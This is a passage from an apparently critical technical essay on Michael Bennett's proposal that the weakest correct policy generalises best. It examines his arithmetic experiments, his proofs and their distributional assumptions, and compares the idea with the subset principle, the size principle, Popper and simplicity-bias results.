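| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 | 2 | .86 | .78 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 | 2.2 | .96 | .93 |

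The clearest result is for addition with 14 examples, where the weakest policies succeeded in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. Only two digits were left to work out, so a learner that memorised the examples and tossed a coin for each remaining digit would succeed 25% of the time. By this simple calculation, the shortest policies did no better than chance. With six examples of addition, the proxies showed no detectable difference.

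The extent is much weaker evidence than the rate, because it doesn't penalize a policy for permitting wrong strings. A policy that permitted all 256 strings would have an extent of 1 without having learned anything. Weak policies permit more strings by definition, so the extent favors them.

It is also unclear what the program searched, because the reported results don't fit Bennett's description. Bennett writes that the possible statements were all the expressions about the eight digits in propositional logic, using "not", "and" and "or". Such expressions can pick out any set of strings. For addition with ten examples, the weakest correct expression would forbid only the ten wrong answers to those examples and permit the other 246 strings. It would accept both 0 and 1 for the missing digit in each of the six unseen cases, so it would never count as having generalised and its extent would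 be exactly 1, whereas the reported figures are .27 and .91 respectively.

The program must therefore have chosen from a narrower set of policies. (This inference, too, comes from checking the definitions, not from Bennett.) His results compare weak and short policies within that set, and the choice of set may partly explain the successes. Any learner has to restrict its options somehow, but the restriction matters a great deal here because, without it, a learner that picks the weakest policy learns nothing about unseen cases.

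### How large the advantage was

Bennett reported in 2023 that the weakest policies generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. The upper figure comes from multiplication with six examples, where both kinds of policy nearly always failed. The printed margins of error match 12 successes against 2 in 256 trials. One success more or fewer for the shortest policies would have changed the ratio of these counts from six to four or twelve, so the upper figure deserves little weight. In four of the other five settings, the reported ratio was between 2 and 3.

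Later descriptions overstated the advantage. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* reports that choosing weak constraints gave a "110 - 500% improvement" in the rate of generalisation, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate. The original result was 1.1 to 5 times the rate, an improvement of 10% to 400%. The same mistake appears in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* and in a two-page summary of the theory, *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025).

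Both versions appear in Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025). In the abstract, Bennett correctly states that weak policies generalise at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones, but in his summary of the relevant chapter he writes that they outperform simple ones by 110% to 500%.

According to the same summary, weak policies have a greater advantage when there are fewer examples. The rates for addition show the opposite, with the ratio rising from 1.1 to 2.8 as the number of examples increases from 6 to 14. For multiplication the ratio falls, but only because of the unreliable figure for six examples. The extents fit the claim for both operations, but a policy can easily achieve a high extent with few examples by permitting almost everything.

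The experiments still support weakness in a small domain. The weakest policies had a higher rate in all six settings, and in four of them the difference was large and reasonably well measured. But both operations use the same 16 inputs and the same search program, so it is hard to tell how far the result extends to larger problems.

### Scale, simplicity or weakness

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett presents his proposal as one of three general strategies for building adaptive systems. He distinguishes these strategies from the tools they can be applied to, which are search, approximation and mixtures of the two. A route planner that tries combinations of turns uses search, while a neural network that adjusts its parameters to fit training data uses approximation.

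Bennett calls the first strategy "scale-maxing", which means increasing computing power, data and model size. His example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He accepts that scale works eventually but objects to how much data and energy it takes. He also argues that models of this kind will always struggle with novelty, because there are few examples of anything new. Experiments with eight-digit strings can't confirm this prediction about large neural networks.

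"Simp-maxing" means choosing simple forms. Bennett includes AIXI, minimum description length and regularisation (methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely). "W-maxing" means choosing the weakest constraints that still meet the requirements. He doesn't regard the two approaches as rivals in every respect, because a system could maximise both simplicity and weakness.

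The second part of w-maxing is to leave decisions to the lowest level that can make them. Bennett compares this to programming in C instead of Python, or using a rewirable chip instead of C. He thinks living things adapt better than computers because their cells and organs solve problems locally. But this is a claim about how to organise a system, and the arithmetic experiments did not test it.

Bennett also uses weakness to explain the success of an existing program. The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues built at DeepMind, finds rules behind sequences of observations. Its rules are universally quantified, meaning they apply to everything of a given kind. Bennett argues that this makes its hypotheses weak, and that the designers' choice of language amounts to a choice of vocabulary.

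This explanation doesn't quite fit his own account of weakness, because his example of a short statement that isn't weak, "All things are blue crabs", is universally quantified. If the engine's hypotheses are weak, it must be because of which universal rules its language allows.

Applying the idea to neural networks is harder still. In 2023 Bennett suggested that language models may make things up because their training minimises error rather than maximising weakness. But in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (2026), he acknowledges that a policy's completions have no direct counterpart in a neural network, and that finding one is an open problem. Nobody can train a network to maximise weakness until someone decides what to count in place of completions.

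### From new proofs to "The Wrong Razor"

The mathematics of the proposal has changed since 2023. *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* (Bennett, 2025) states that the earlier formal presentation contained flaws that undermined its claims of optimality, and offers alternative proofs. The experiments did not depend on the proofs, so the flaws do not affect their results.

*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, a preprint without peer review, connects weakness with regret. It considers an agent that bets on whether an outcome will be 0 or 1 and whose memory may fail to distinguish some situations. The normalised regret of a bet compares it with the best bet available to someone who could tell the situations apart:

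normalised regret = 1 − (chance that the bet wins) / (chance that the best bet wins)

Suppose two situations are equally common, and the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. An agent that can't tell them apart has to treat them alike. If it always bets on 1, it has no regret in the first situation. In the second, it wins with probability 0.2 and the best bet wins with probability 0.8, so its regret is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Its average regret is 0.375. Always betting on 0 gives an average of about 0.444, and randomising between the two bets gives something in between.

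Bennett calls the lowest average regret the memory allows, here 0.375, the weighted forgetting cost K_ρ(M) of the memory M. To act as if its memory were perfect, the agent must in effect forget the situations in which its single bet is wrong, and K_ρ(M) is the smallest total cost of doing so. Any further regret comes from a bad policy. In this example, an agent that always bets on 0 has about 0.069 of regret on top of the 0.375. Bennett proves that the forgetting cost is also a shortfall in a weighted form of weakness, on a task he constructs from the situations and bets.

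Bennett brings these ideas together in *The Wrong Razor*, which appeared in two versions in April and June 2026. The paper argues that simplicity depends on the choice of code, and it describes weakness as the number of further commitments that remain compatible with a correct policy. The forgetting cost also reappears there. Under what he calls the canonical independent prior, the best policy for a memory M generalises with probability e^(−K_ρ(M)), which would be about 0.69 for the two situations above.

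In the June abstract, Bennett claims that weakness "does survive every recoding". This is true if recoding only gives the same facts new names or longer symbols, since the number of completions stays the same, but not if the facts themselves change. Suppose policy A permits three complete descriptions of the world and policy B permits two others. If the vocabulary gains a fact that A's descriptions settle but B's leave open, each of B's descriptions splits into two. B then permits four descriptions to A's three, so it becomes the weaker policy.

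Bennett would presumably answer that a vocabulary represents a body, which an agent can't change as easily as a programmer changes a code. That works for an animal or a robot with fixed sensors, but it is less convincing for a designer who has to choose a vocabulary for a new learner, as the designers of the Apperception Engine did. Because continuous quantities give infinitely many possibilities to count, *The Wrong Razor* replaces the count with a measure μ. Bennett claims that this version does not depend on how one parameterises the quantities, but a learner still needs a particular measure.

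Bennett ends by proposing two ideal agents to replace AIXI. BAGI maximises weakness within a fixed embodiment, so it has to find the weakest correct policy that its given vocabulary can express. UNAGI maximises weakness across embodiments.

In the repaired example, which is a very small case, BAGI would choose {j, k} over {z}. UNAGI's problem is much harder. A raw count of completions can't compare two bodies fairly, because adding facts to a vocabulary never lowers a statement's count and usually raises it. A comparison also needs a goal that both bodies can share, so Bennett defines an "uninstantiated task", which states a goal without reference to any vocabulary and yields a version of the task for each body. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* he notes that optimising the body means searching an infinite space of embodiments, which he expects to happen by trial and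 error or by selection, as in evolution.

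## The argument that the weakest correct policy generalises best

Bennett's case for weakness rests mainly on a proof. He claims that a learner has the best chance of generalising if it picks the weakest policy that is correct for its examples, and that any stronger choice lowers the chance. The proof has three premises:

1. A policy generalises to a larger task if it permits every output that the task requires.
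2. All tasks are equally likely.
3. The number of completions is the right measure of how much a policy permits.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* later replaced the 2023 proofs, but *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results*, also from 2023, keeps the same definitions and still assumes that tasks are equally likely.

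### The count behind the proof

In the repaired version of Bennett's example, the learner knows the correct outputs for two inputs, and the policies {z} and {j, k} both fit them. Three other complete statements don't complete either input: {a, f, c, d, j}, {a, f, c, h, j, k} and {e, f, g, h, j, k}. A larger task could require any of the 2³ = 8 possible selections of these unseen outputs.

{j, k} permits two of the three unseen outputs, so it permits everything that is required in 2² = 4 of the eight cases. {z} permits none of them and passes only when the larger task requires nothing new. Their chances are therefore 1/2 and 1/8. In general, if a policy permits w of n unseen outputs, then

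chance of generalising = 2^w / 2^n

Each further output that a policy permits doubles its chance of generalising. Bennett measures weakness over all completions, not only the unseen ones, but this doesn't affect the ranking of correct policies because they all permit the same outputs for the known inputs. Their total weakness therefore exceeds w by the same amount, which is 2 in this example.

Bennett argues separately that choosing the weakest policy is necessary to maximise the chance of generalising. A policy that permits fewer outputs than the larger task requires can't generalise to it, and the weakest policy is the most likely to permit enough. This argument is incomplete, because a policy can permit enough outputs and still leave out one that the task requires. Necessity still follows from the count, because a policy that permits fewer unseen outputs always has a lower chance of generalising.

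The count works well for comparing policies, but it implies that most of them are very unlikely to generalise. Suppose there are 100 unseen outputs, and one policy permits 60 of them while another permits 50. The weaker policy, which permits 60, is about a thousand times as likely to generalise, but its chance of doing so is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion.

### Permitting the right outputs, or only the right outputs

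The count includes every task for which the policy permits all the required outputs, even if it also permits wrong ones. But Bennett defines a correct policy as one that permits exactly the correct outputs, and he says a policy generalises to a task only if it is correct in this sense.

The policies {j, k} and {z} differ on the new input {a, f}. Two complete statements contain this input, so there are four possible sets of correct outputs. Of the two statements, {j, k} permits only {a, f, c, h, j, k}, and {z} permits neither.

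| Correct outputs for {a, f} | {j, k} permits them all | {j, k} is exactly right | {z} permits them all | {z} is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {a, f, c, d, j} only | No | No | No | No |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both | No | No | No | No |
| Chance | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

{j, k} is twice as likely to pass if it only has to permit the correct outputs, but it loses this advantage if it must match them exactly.

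The same is true of every task. For fixed inputs, a policy permits one set of outputs. The policy is correct if that set is the right one and incorrect otherwise, however many outputs the set contains. If every set is equally likely to be the right one, then every policy that fits the examples has the same chance of generalising. This argument is not in Bennett's papers, but it uses only his definitions.

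It also changes the meaning of several of Bennett's other results. He notes that for a learner with no information, the best hypothesis is the empty statement, which assumes nothing and so contradicts nothing. The count gives this statement a chance of 1, but under exact equality it is correct only for tasks in which every possible output is correct.

In 2024 Bennett defined the best proxy as the one whose ranking of policies most closely matches their chances of generalising. But if all policies are equally likely to generalise, the best proxy ranks no policy above any other. Ranking by weakness would then be wrong for every pair of policies that differ in weakness.

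Bennett also claims that no proxy does at least as well as weakness in every task and better in at least one. Under exact equality, the same is true of every proxy, because whenever two proxies select policies that behave differently, the first policy is exactly correct for some task where the second is not. AIXI's Pareto optimality turned out to be trivial for much the same reason.

The proof uses exact equality for the examples and the looser criterion for everything else. If a policy only had to permit the correct outputs even for the examples, the learner could always choose the empty statement and ignore them.

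Such a combination can make sense, for example in a library catalogue search, where the reader would rather see a few irrelevant titles than miss the book they want. But the reader still has to pick a book from the list. Bennett's learner likewise has to select one output from those its policy permits, and it completes the task only if that output is correct.

Suppose a new input has m possible outputs, each equally likely to be the only correct one. A policy that permits w of them includes the correct output with probability w/m. If it does, a learner that picks at random among the permitted outputs chooses the correct one with probability 1/w. The learner's overall chance of being correct is therefore (w/m) × (1/w) = 1/m for any w of at least 1, so the policy's weakness makes no difference.

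### If every input has an answer

A defender of weakness could reply that a task should have at least one correct output for every input. A chess position with no winning continuation would then not be an input to the task of winning. This requirement rules out the first row of the table, the only row in which {z} was exactly right. {j, k} then has a 1/3 chance of being exactly right, and {z} has none.

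This requirement is reasonable and favors {j, k}, but it only penalizes policies that have no answer for some input. A policy that permitted both completions of {a, f} would also be exactly right in one case out of three, even though it is weaker than {j, k}.

In some cases, the requirement even favors the stronger policy. Suppose there are two new inputs. One policy permits ten outputs for the first and none for the second, while another permits one output for each. The first policy is weaker because it permits eight more completions, but it can't be correct for any task that includes both inputs. The requirement therefore supports choosing a policy that permits an output for every input, which may not be the weakest one.

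Bennett's arithmetic experiments used exact equality. If all output sets had been equally likely, weak policies should have had no advantage. Their higher success rate must therefore depend on something the proof leaves out, such as the regularity of addition and multiplication or the set of policies that the program searched.

### Equally likely tasks

Bennett defends the uniform distribution over tasks by arguing that the environment is impartial. On this view, the only value judgement built into the environment is that things either exist or don't, so it doesn't favor one goal over another.

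The tasks that learners face come from people, animals and engineers, who are not impartial, though the environment may well be. Far more animals need to find food than need to sort pebbles, for example. Impartiality alone also doesn't determine a distribution, as the urn example showed.

If all sets of correct outputs for given inputs are equally likely, each unseen output has an independent 50% chance of being correct. This is essentially the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem. Weak policies seem to escape the theorem only because the count doesn't penalize them for permitting wrong outputs.

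### Exchangeable requirements

*The Wrong Razor* uses a less restrictive assumption, which is that the unseen requirements are exchangeable. This means that the probability of a set of them depends only on how many there are, not on which ones they are. The paper claims that, under this assumption, the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected success.

Suppose a larger task requires k of the n unseen outputs. If the requirements are exchangeable, all C(n, k) ways of choosing k outputs are equally likely, where C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!). A policy that permits w unseen outputs covers C(w, k) of these choices, so

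chance that the policy permits all k = C(w, k) / C(n, k)

This formula follows directly from the definition of exchangeability and does not come from the paper. The table applies it to the two policies, one permitting 60 of 100 unseen outputs and the other 50.

| Required outputs | Policy that permits 60 | Policy that permits 50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 36% | 25% | 1.4 |
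| 5 | 7.3% | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.06% | 7.3 |

The weaker policy does better in every row, so the learner doesn't need to know how many outputs the task will require. This improves on the 2023 argument, where about half of all possible outputs were correct in a typical task and nearly every policy failed. In the small example, averaging the formula over all eight selections gives 1/2 for {j, k} and 1/8 for {z}, as before.

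Exchangeability is still a strong assumption, because it prevents the learner from learning from the examples which new outputs are likely. Suppose a learner has seen a thousand correct sums, but not 2 + 2. If the unseen outputs are exchangeable, "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" are equally likely to be required. Lattimore and Hutter's objection to the uniform distribution therefore also applies here.

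The assumption also fails when each input has exactly one correct output, as in arithmetic. Suppose two new inputs each have six possible outputs, all equally likely to be the correct one. One policy permits seven outputs, all six for the first input and one for the second. Another permits six, three for each input. The weaker policy permits both correct outputs with probability 1 × 1/6, or about 17%. The stronger one does so with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. So the weakest policy can be less likely to generalise than a stronger one, even without a penalty for permitting wrong outputs.

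### Requirements with unequal chances

If some outputs are more likely to be required than others, a learner should care about which outputs it excludes as well as how many. Let q_u be the probability that a task requires output u, and suppose the requirements are independent. Then

chance that the policy permits everything required = product of (1 − q_u) over all the outputs u that it excludes

A policy that excludes two outputs, each with a 1% chance of being required, passes with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. A policy that excludes only one output passes with probability 0.5 if that output has a 50% chance of being required. The first policy is therefore more likely to pass, even though the second is weaker.

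Bennett (2026) tested how much such differences matter in *No Selves, No Consciousness*. He generated small random worlds with 32 to 64 states and vocabularies of 9 to 13 facts. Each learning problem included a version of the choice between {z} and {j, k}, which the examples could not settle. He compared the weakest correct policy, the shortest correct policy and a randomly chosen correct policy. The table gives regret in bits, and a policy with one bit of regret has half the best policy's odds of generalising.

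| Chances of the unseen requirements | Policy | Mean regret | Share of cases in which it was the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Weakest | 0 | 100% |
| All equal | Shortest | 13.0 | – |
| All equal | Random | 70.1 | – |
| Unequal | Weakest | 0.2 | 92% |
| Unequal | Shortest | 7.3 | 70% |
| Unequal | Random | 38.1 | 8% |

The weakest and shortest policies differed in about 31% of the problems. When all requirements were equally likely, the shortest policy lost 13 bits on average, a factor of about 8,000 in the odds. Choosing the weakest policy also did well when the requirements were not equally likely, but it was not always the best choice.

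These results show that the ranking by weakness tolerates random variation in the chances. They don't support the criterion for passing a task, because the scoring appears to assume it. If passing required exact equality, all correct policies would tie when the chances are equal, so the random choice would have no regret either.

The unequal chances also came from a single distribution, with a mean of about 0.26, and were unrelated to the content of the outputs. Excluding any one output therefore does the same harm on average when the individual values are unknown, and this suits weakness best. A harder test would make the requirements follow a pattern, for example by making outputs that obey the rules of addition much more likely than outputs that break them.

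Bennett's preprint on regret and forgetting uses a weighted form of weakness, which suits unequal chances better than a plain count. If each excluded output has weight −ln(1 − q_u), the policy whose excluded outputs have the lowest total weight is the most likely to pass. But finding the weights then becomes the difficult part of learning, because a learner that knew q_u for every output would already know a great deal about the task.

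### An outside assessment

Few other researchers have assessed the proofs in print. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, briefly compares them with his own results on the internal structure an agent needs to perform well. He describes Bennett's framework as a distinct approach that depends on additional assumptions, including exchangeability, and notes that it doesn't establish direct analogues of his main theorems.

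One of those theorems makes a useful comparison. Like Bennett's forgetting cost, it concerns an agent that bets on an event and whose memory may fail to distinguish two histories. Suppose the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. If the agent's memory merges such a pair in a share s of the tests, then

average regret ≥ (s/2) · 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

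With γ = 0.4 and s = 1, the agent's average regret is at least 0.44. An agent that always bets on the event reaches this minimum if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Its regret is 0 after the first history, where it makes the best bet, and 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89 after the second.

Nayebi specifies which tests the agent faces and proves what it must remember to do well on them, so he needs no uniform or exchangeable distribution over all possible tasks. His conclusions are therefore narrower, and he stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Bennett wants a rule for requirements that nobody has specified yet, so he has to assume something about all of them. Nayebi identifies those assumptions correctly in a short comparison, but he does not check the proofs.

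### What the count depends on

Some policies can be compared for weakness without counting. {j, k} permits everything that {z} permits, plus two more statements. As long as a policy only has to permit the required outputs, {j, k} therefore does at least as well as {z} in every task, whatever the probabilities are. We can call two policies nested when one permits everything the other does.

When each policy permits something that the other excludes, the count decides, and adding a fact to the vocabulary can reverse the ranking.

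Exchangeability depends on the vocabulary in the same way. Suppose a learner's outputs are "rain", "snow" and "dry", and a task will require exactly one of them. If they are exchangeable, "dry" has a probability of 1/3. Now add a fact about wind that divides only dry days, into calm and windy ones. If the resulting four outputs are exchangeable, dry weather has a probability of 1/2, although nothing about the weather has changed.

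In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett objects to priors based on description length because a change of vocabulary can change which descriptions count as short. That is true, but a change of vocabulary can also change which policies count as weak.

Instead of a count, *The Wrong Razor* uses a measure μ that assigns a size to each set of outcomes. This size is supposed to stay the same under reparameterisation (describing the same quantities with different variables). The paper also claims that choosing the weakest policy by this measure gives the best worst-case guarantee over a class of exchangeable uncertainties.

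Whether one policy is weaker than another can depend on the measure μ. For example, policy A might permit squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and policy B squares with sides between 1 and 2 metres. If μ is spread evenly over side lengths, the policies are equally weak. If μ is spread evenly over areas, B is three times as weak as A, because B covers areas from 1 to 4 square metres and A covers areas from 0 to 1.

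The claim about reparameterisation is correct once somebody has chosen μ. We can then describe the squares by side or by area and get the same answer, as long as we convert μ along with the squares. But the learner needs to know whether to spread μ evenly over sides or over areas, so the answer still depends on vocabulary through the choice of μ.

For any two policies that aren't nested, we can choose μ to make either one the weaker, by giving enough weight to an outcome that only it permits. This closely resembles Bennett's own argument against simplicity, that a suitable code can turn almost any prior into a simplicity prior. Weakness keeps one advantage for nested policies, since no choice of μ can make {z} weaker than {j, k}, whereas a code can make either of them shorter.

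### Whether the implied prior sums to one

Bennett also treats the chance of generalising as a prior over statements:

p(h) = 2^(weakness of h) / 2^(number of statements in the language)

A program can calculate these values because the vocabulary is finite, which is an advantage over Solomonoff's prior. Bennett calls his prior universal only in a very limited sense, since it covers just the statements that the vocabulary can express. He adds that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements sum to one.

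His own example contradicts this last claim. The language as he prints it contains six complete statements, none of which contains another, so each has a weakness of 1 and a probability of 2/64. They are all mutually exclusive by his definition, but their probabilities sum to 12/64, or about 0.19.

The probabilities can also sum to more than 1. Bennett calls two statements mutually exclusive if neither is a completion of the other, so {j}, {k} and {d} qualify even though they can all be true together. In the original example they permit 5, 5 and 4 complete statements, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, a total of 5/4.

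The values need not sum to one, because each is the chance that a policy passes a random task, and several policies can pass the same task. The printed formula is therefore a score rather than a probability distribution over hypotheses. The error is minor, since dividing every value by their total would give a proper prior with the same ranking.

### Ruling out as much as possible

Several fields have reasons to do the opposite and choose the hypothesis that excludes the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes a case from particle physics, where physicists explain why certain reactions never occur by proposing conservation laws that those reactions would break. In 2008, Oliver Schulte published a method that selects laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible.

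Schulte's method rules out every reaction that the observed ones don't imply. For example, if particle A can turn into B, and B into C, then any quantity conserved in both steps has the same value for A and C, so a conservation law that permits both steps must also permit A to turn into C. Applied to the available data, the method makes exactly the same predictions as the conservation of charge, baryon number and the lepton numbers in the Standard Model. An extended version, which can also propose undetected particles, rediscovered the electron antineutrino.

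The weakest hypothesis would have been useless here, because a theory with no conservation laws permits every observed reaction but doesn't explain why other reactions never happen.

### Learning from positive examples

Language learning raises the same problem. Children hear many grammatical sentences, but people rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. English speakers say "she gave the library a book", but most would reject "she donated the library a book". If a child's grammar permits the second sentence, no correct sentence will contradict that grammar, whereas ordinary conversation can reveal that a grammar is too narrow.

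Robert Berwick drew on this asymmetry in the 1980s to propose the subset principle. When one candidate language contains another and both fit the sentences heard so far, the learner should choose the smaller one. This is the reverse of Bennett's rule for nested policies, the case where his argument is most secure.

The mathematical background is E. Mark Gold's 1967 study of which languages a learner could identify from positive examples alone. For example, the first language in a family might contain only the word "a", the second "a" and "aa", and so on. A learner that always guesses the smallest language containing every word heard so far will settle on the right one once it has heard the longest word.

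If the family also includes the infinite language that contains every string of a's, the same learner never identifies that language, because each new longest word leads to another finite guess. A learner that guesses the infinite language after hearing enough words can be wrong forever if the true language is finite. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in this enlarged family.

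Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that, to avoid this problem, each language in a family must have a finite set of telltale examples, such that no smaller language within it in the family contains them all. Once the learner has heard these examples, it can adopt the language without risk of choosing one that is too large. The subset principle is therefore reliable only for families that meet this condition, much as the case for weakness depends on the distribution of tasks.

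### The size principle

The subset principle forbids large hypotheses but doesn't measure how much worse they are. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed a way to do this, called the size principle. If examples are random draws from the true concept, a concept with |h| members gives each example a probability of 1/|h|. For n independent examples,

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

If somebody has a concept in mind that applies to numbers from 1 to 100, they might give 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. These examples fit both "even numbers", which has 50 members, and "powers of two", which has 6 if we leave out 1. If the examples were picked at random from the concept, they are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two", because four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two.

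Bennett's score favors the larger concept. If we treated 2^w as a prior weight and the concepts as policies, "even numbers" would start with 2^44 times the weight of "powers of two". The four examples would barely reduce this lead. The learner would need 15 random examples, all of them powers of two, before it considered "powers of two" more probable. (This is an invented comparison, since Bennett does not apply his theory to random draws from a concept.)

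The size principle depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose the learner picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 itself and asks whether each belongs to the concept. Both hypotheses predict a yes for all four numbers, so the examples no longer favor either. To distinguish between the hypotheses, the learner would have to ask about a number such as 10.

Bennett's learner is closer to this second case. For each known input, it is told all the correct outputs and can infer that the rest are wrong. This gives it negative evidence about known inputs, but it gets no evidence about unknown ones. The size principle shows that Bennett's conclusion can fail when the examples are a random sample of what the true rule permits, though it doesn't refute his argument.

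### Bold hypotheses

Karl Popper preferred strong hypotheses because he held that a theory is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. "The train leaves at 9:14" rules out more than "the train leaves in the morning", which makes it more useful and easier to refute. Popper therefore thought scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them.

Bennett argues that a less specific statement is more likely to be true because it contradicts fewer possibilities. Popper also accepted that a weaker claim is at least as probable as a stronger one that entails it. But he concluded that science can't be aiming at high probability, since anyone can achieve that by saying very little.

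The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument about ravens. After seeing a black raven, one ornithologist conjectures that all ravens are black, and gives up the conjecture only if a raven of another colour appears. A skeptical colleague never goes beyond the evidence. The skeptic makes no false claims, but never gives the right answer if all ravens are black. The first ornithologist eventually settles on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black.

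A learner that always chose the weakest claim consistent with its observations would reason like a skeptic about induction. After seeing only black ravens, it would conclude that those ravens were black and leave the colour of the others open. To predict the colour of the next raven, it must either adopt a stronger claim than the evidence requires or have a vocabulary that can't express the weaker one.

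Weakness also can't settle Goodman's puzzle about green and grue emeralds. If we fix when grue switches from green to blue, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each permit one sequence of colours, so they are equally weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the rule that predicts green until a blue emerald appears, because this rule eventually settles on the truth whether the emeralds are all green or switch later. A rule that keeps predicting an imminent switch never settles if all emeralds are green. This argument doesn't depend on the vocabulary, but it does depend on which sequences are possible.

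Boldness also has limits, because someone who keeps a bold conjecture until the evidence refutes it could stay wrong forever. Suppose the two hypotheses are that all ravens are black with finitely many exceptions, and that all ravens are white with finitely many exceptions. No finite number of observations can refute either, because any ravens of the other colour could be exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests switching whenever more than 70% of the observed ravens have the other colour, which eventually gives the right answer.

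A bold conjecture is a good choice if later evidence can correct it without too much loss. When no correction is possible, the choice depends more on which kind of mistake does more harm. A weak constraint suits an emergency exit, because the exit should open for anyone, including people the designers never thought of. It doesn't suit a medicine cabinet on a children's ward, which should open only for people known to need access.

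## Why short hypotheses and weak hypotheses often coincide

Short hypotheses often predict well, so anyone who thinks length is irrelevant has to explain why. Bennett (2024) argues that short hypotheses succeed because they tend to be weak, and that they tend to be weak because of how people and other organisms acquire their vocabularies. Other researchers have found a different link in physical models and neural networks, where many more settings produce simple behavior than complicated behavior.

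### A common cause

A confounder affects two things and so makes one look like the cause of the other. In Bennett's example, people picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people because serious injuries both bring the ambulance and cause the deaths. In his account, weakness is a confounder because it makes a hypothesis generalise and also tends to make the hypothesis short, so shortness looks like the cause of generalisation.

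He first removes all limits on the vocabulary. A fact is a set of states, so an unlimited vocabulary contains every set of states. The statement {raining, windy} holds in certain states, and the set of those states is also a fact, which we could call "blustery". The statement {blustery} therefore holds in the same states but uses one fact instead of two. Since every statement has an equivalent of length one, length can't favor any policy over another.

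The printed proof needs a small repair that is not in Bennett's paper. He calls two statements equivalent if they have the same completions, and a completion must contain every fact in the original statement. The statement {raining, windy} is a completion of itself but not of {blustery}, so the two aren't equivalent. By this definition, a statement is equivalent only to itself. The proof works if we count only complete statements, as Bennett did in his eleven-fact example, because a full description of a rainy and windy state also includes "blustery".

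The second step assumes a finite vocabulary, which Bennett justifies by the physical limit on how much information a bounded region can hold. With a finite vocabulary, some behaviors can't be named by a single fact, so statements differ in length. He uses an example with two compatible facts, a and b, to prove that length and weakness can rank all statements the same way. The shorter statements {a} and {b} have two completions each, and the longer statement {a, b} has one.

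Length and weakness agree in this example because {a} is {a, b} with one fact removed, and removing a fact never makes a statement stronger. They can disagree only when neither statement contains the other.

Counting alone makes shortness and weakness coincide to some extent. Suppose a vocabulary consists of the possible answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions. A statement that answers three questions permits 2^7 = 128 complete descriptions, and one that answers four permits 64, whichever questions they answer, so the shorter statement is always weaker. But if we add a single fact meaning "the answer to all ten questions is yes", a statement of that fact has length one and permits only one description. How often shortness and weakness coincide therefore depends on how many such facts the vocabulary contains.

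### Vocabularies shaped by selection

Bennett argues that short hypotheses and weak hypotheses often coincide because selection shapes real vocabularies. Engineers try to make a programming language as versatile as its purpose allows. Natural selection favors organisms that adapt to new situations, which Bennett takes to mean organisms with weak policies. Vocabularies also have to stay small, because each new fact can double the number of possible statements. Twenty facts allow up to about a million statements and thirty up to about a billion, which makes the search much harder for a learner. A small vocabulary that can still express weak policies has to express them briefly.

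The argument that selection gives weak hypotheses short names is plausible but not a proof. Selection should give short names to whatever people need often, and that may be quite specific. The European emergency number 112, for example, has a specific use, but it is short because people have to remember it and dial it quickly. If short names go to whatever was useful in the past, short hypotheses may succeed because they resemble earlier successes, whether or not they are weak.

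The argument also relies on Bennett's earlier proofs that weakness leads to generalisation, which assume that all tasks are equally likely. That assumption is hard to reconcile with selection, which favours some tasks over others. Bennett could reply that selection chooses the vocabulary and that tasks are equally likely within it, but he would need a reason to expect that.

Bennett also credits the success of the Apperception Engine to the weakness of its universal rules. Suppose, though, that each of twenty lamps in a row flashes just after the lamp on its left. One general rule covers them all. A list of twenty separate rules is longer but also weaker, because it leaves open what a twenty-first lamp would do. A program that predicts the new lamp correctly must have chosen the shorter and stronger hypothesis, so length explains the success better than weakness does here.

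### More settings for simple outputs

The rival account starts from the number of ways to produce each behavior. For example, suppose an artificial neuron has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them produce the function "always 0" and four produce "always 1". The other eleven each produce a different function. A setting chosen uniformly at random therefore produces a constant function more than half the time.

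Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, gave a general form of this result. If we feed random inputs into a map, the probability P(x) of getting the output x satisfies approximately

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually obtained by compression. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output of complexity 10 bits can come from at most about one input in a thousand, and an output of complexity 30 bits from at most about one in a billion.

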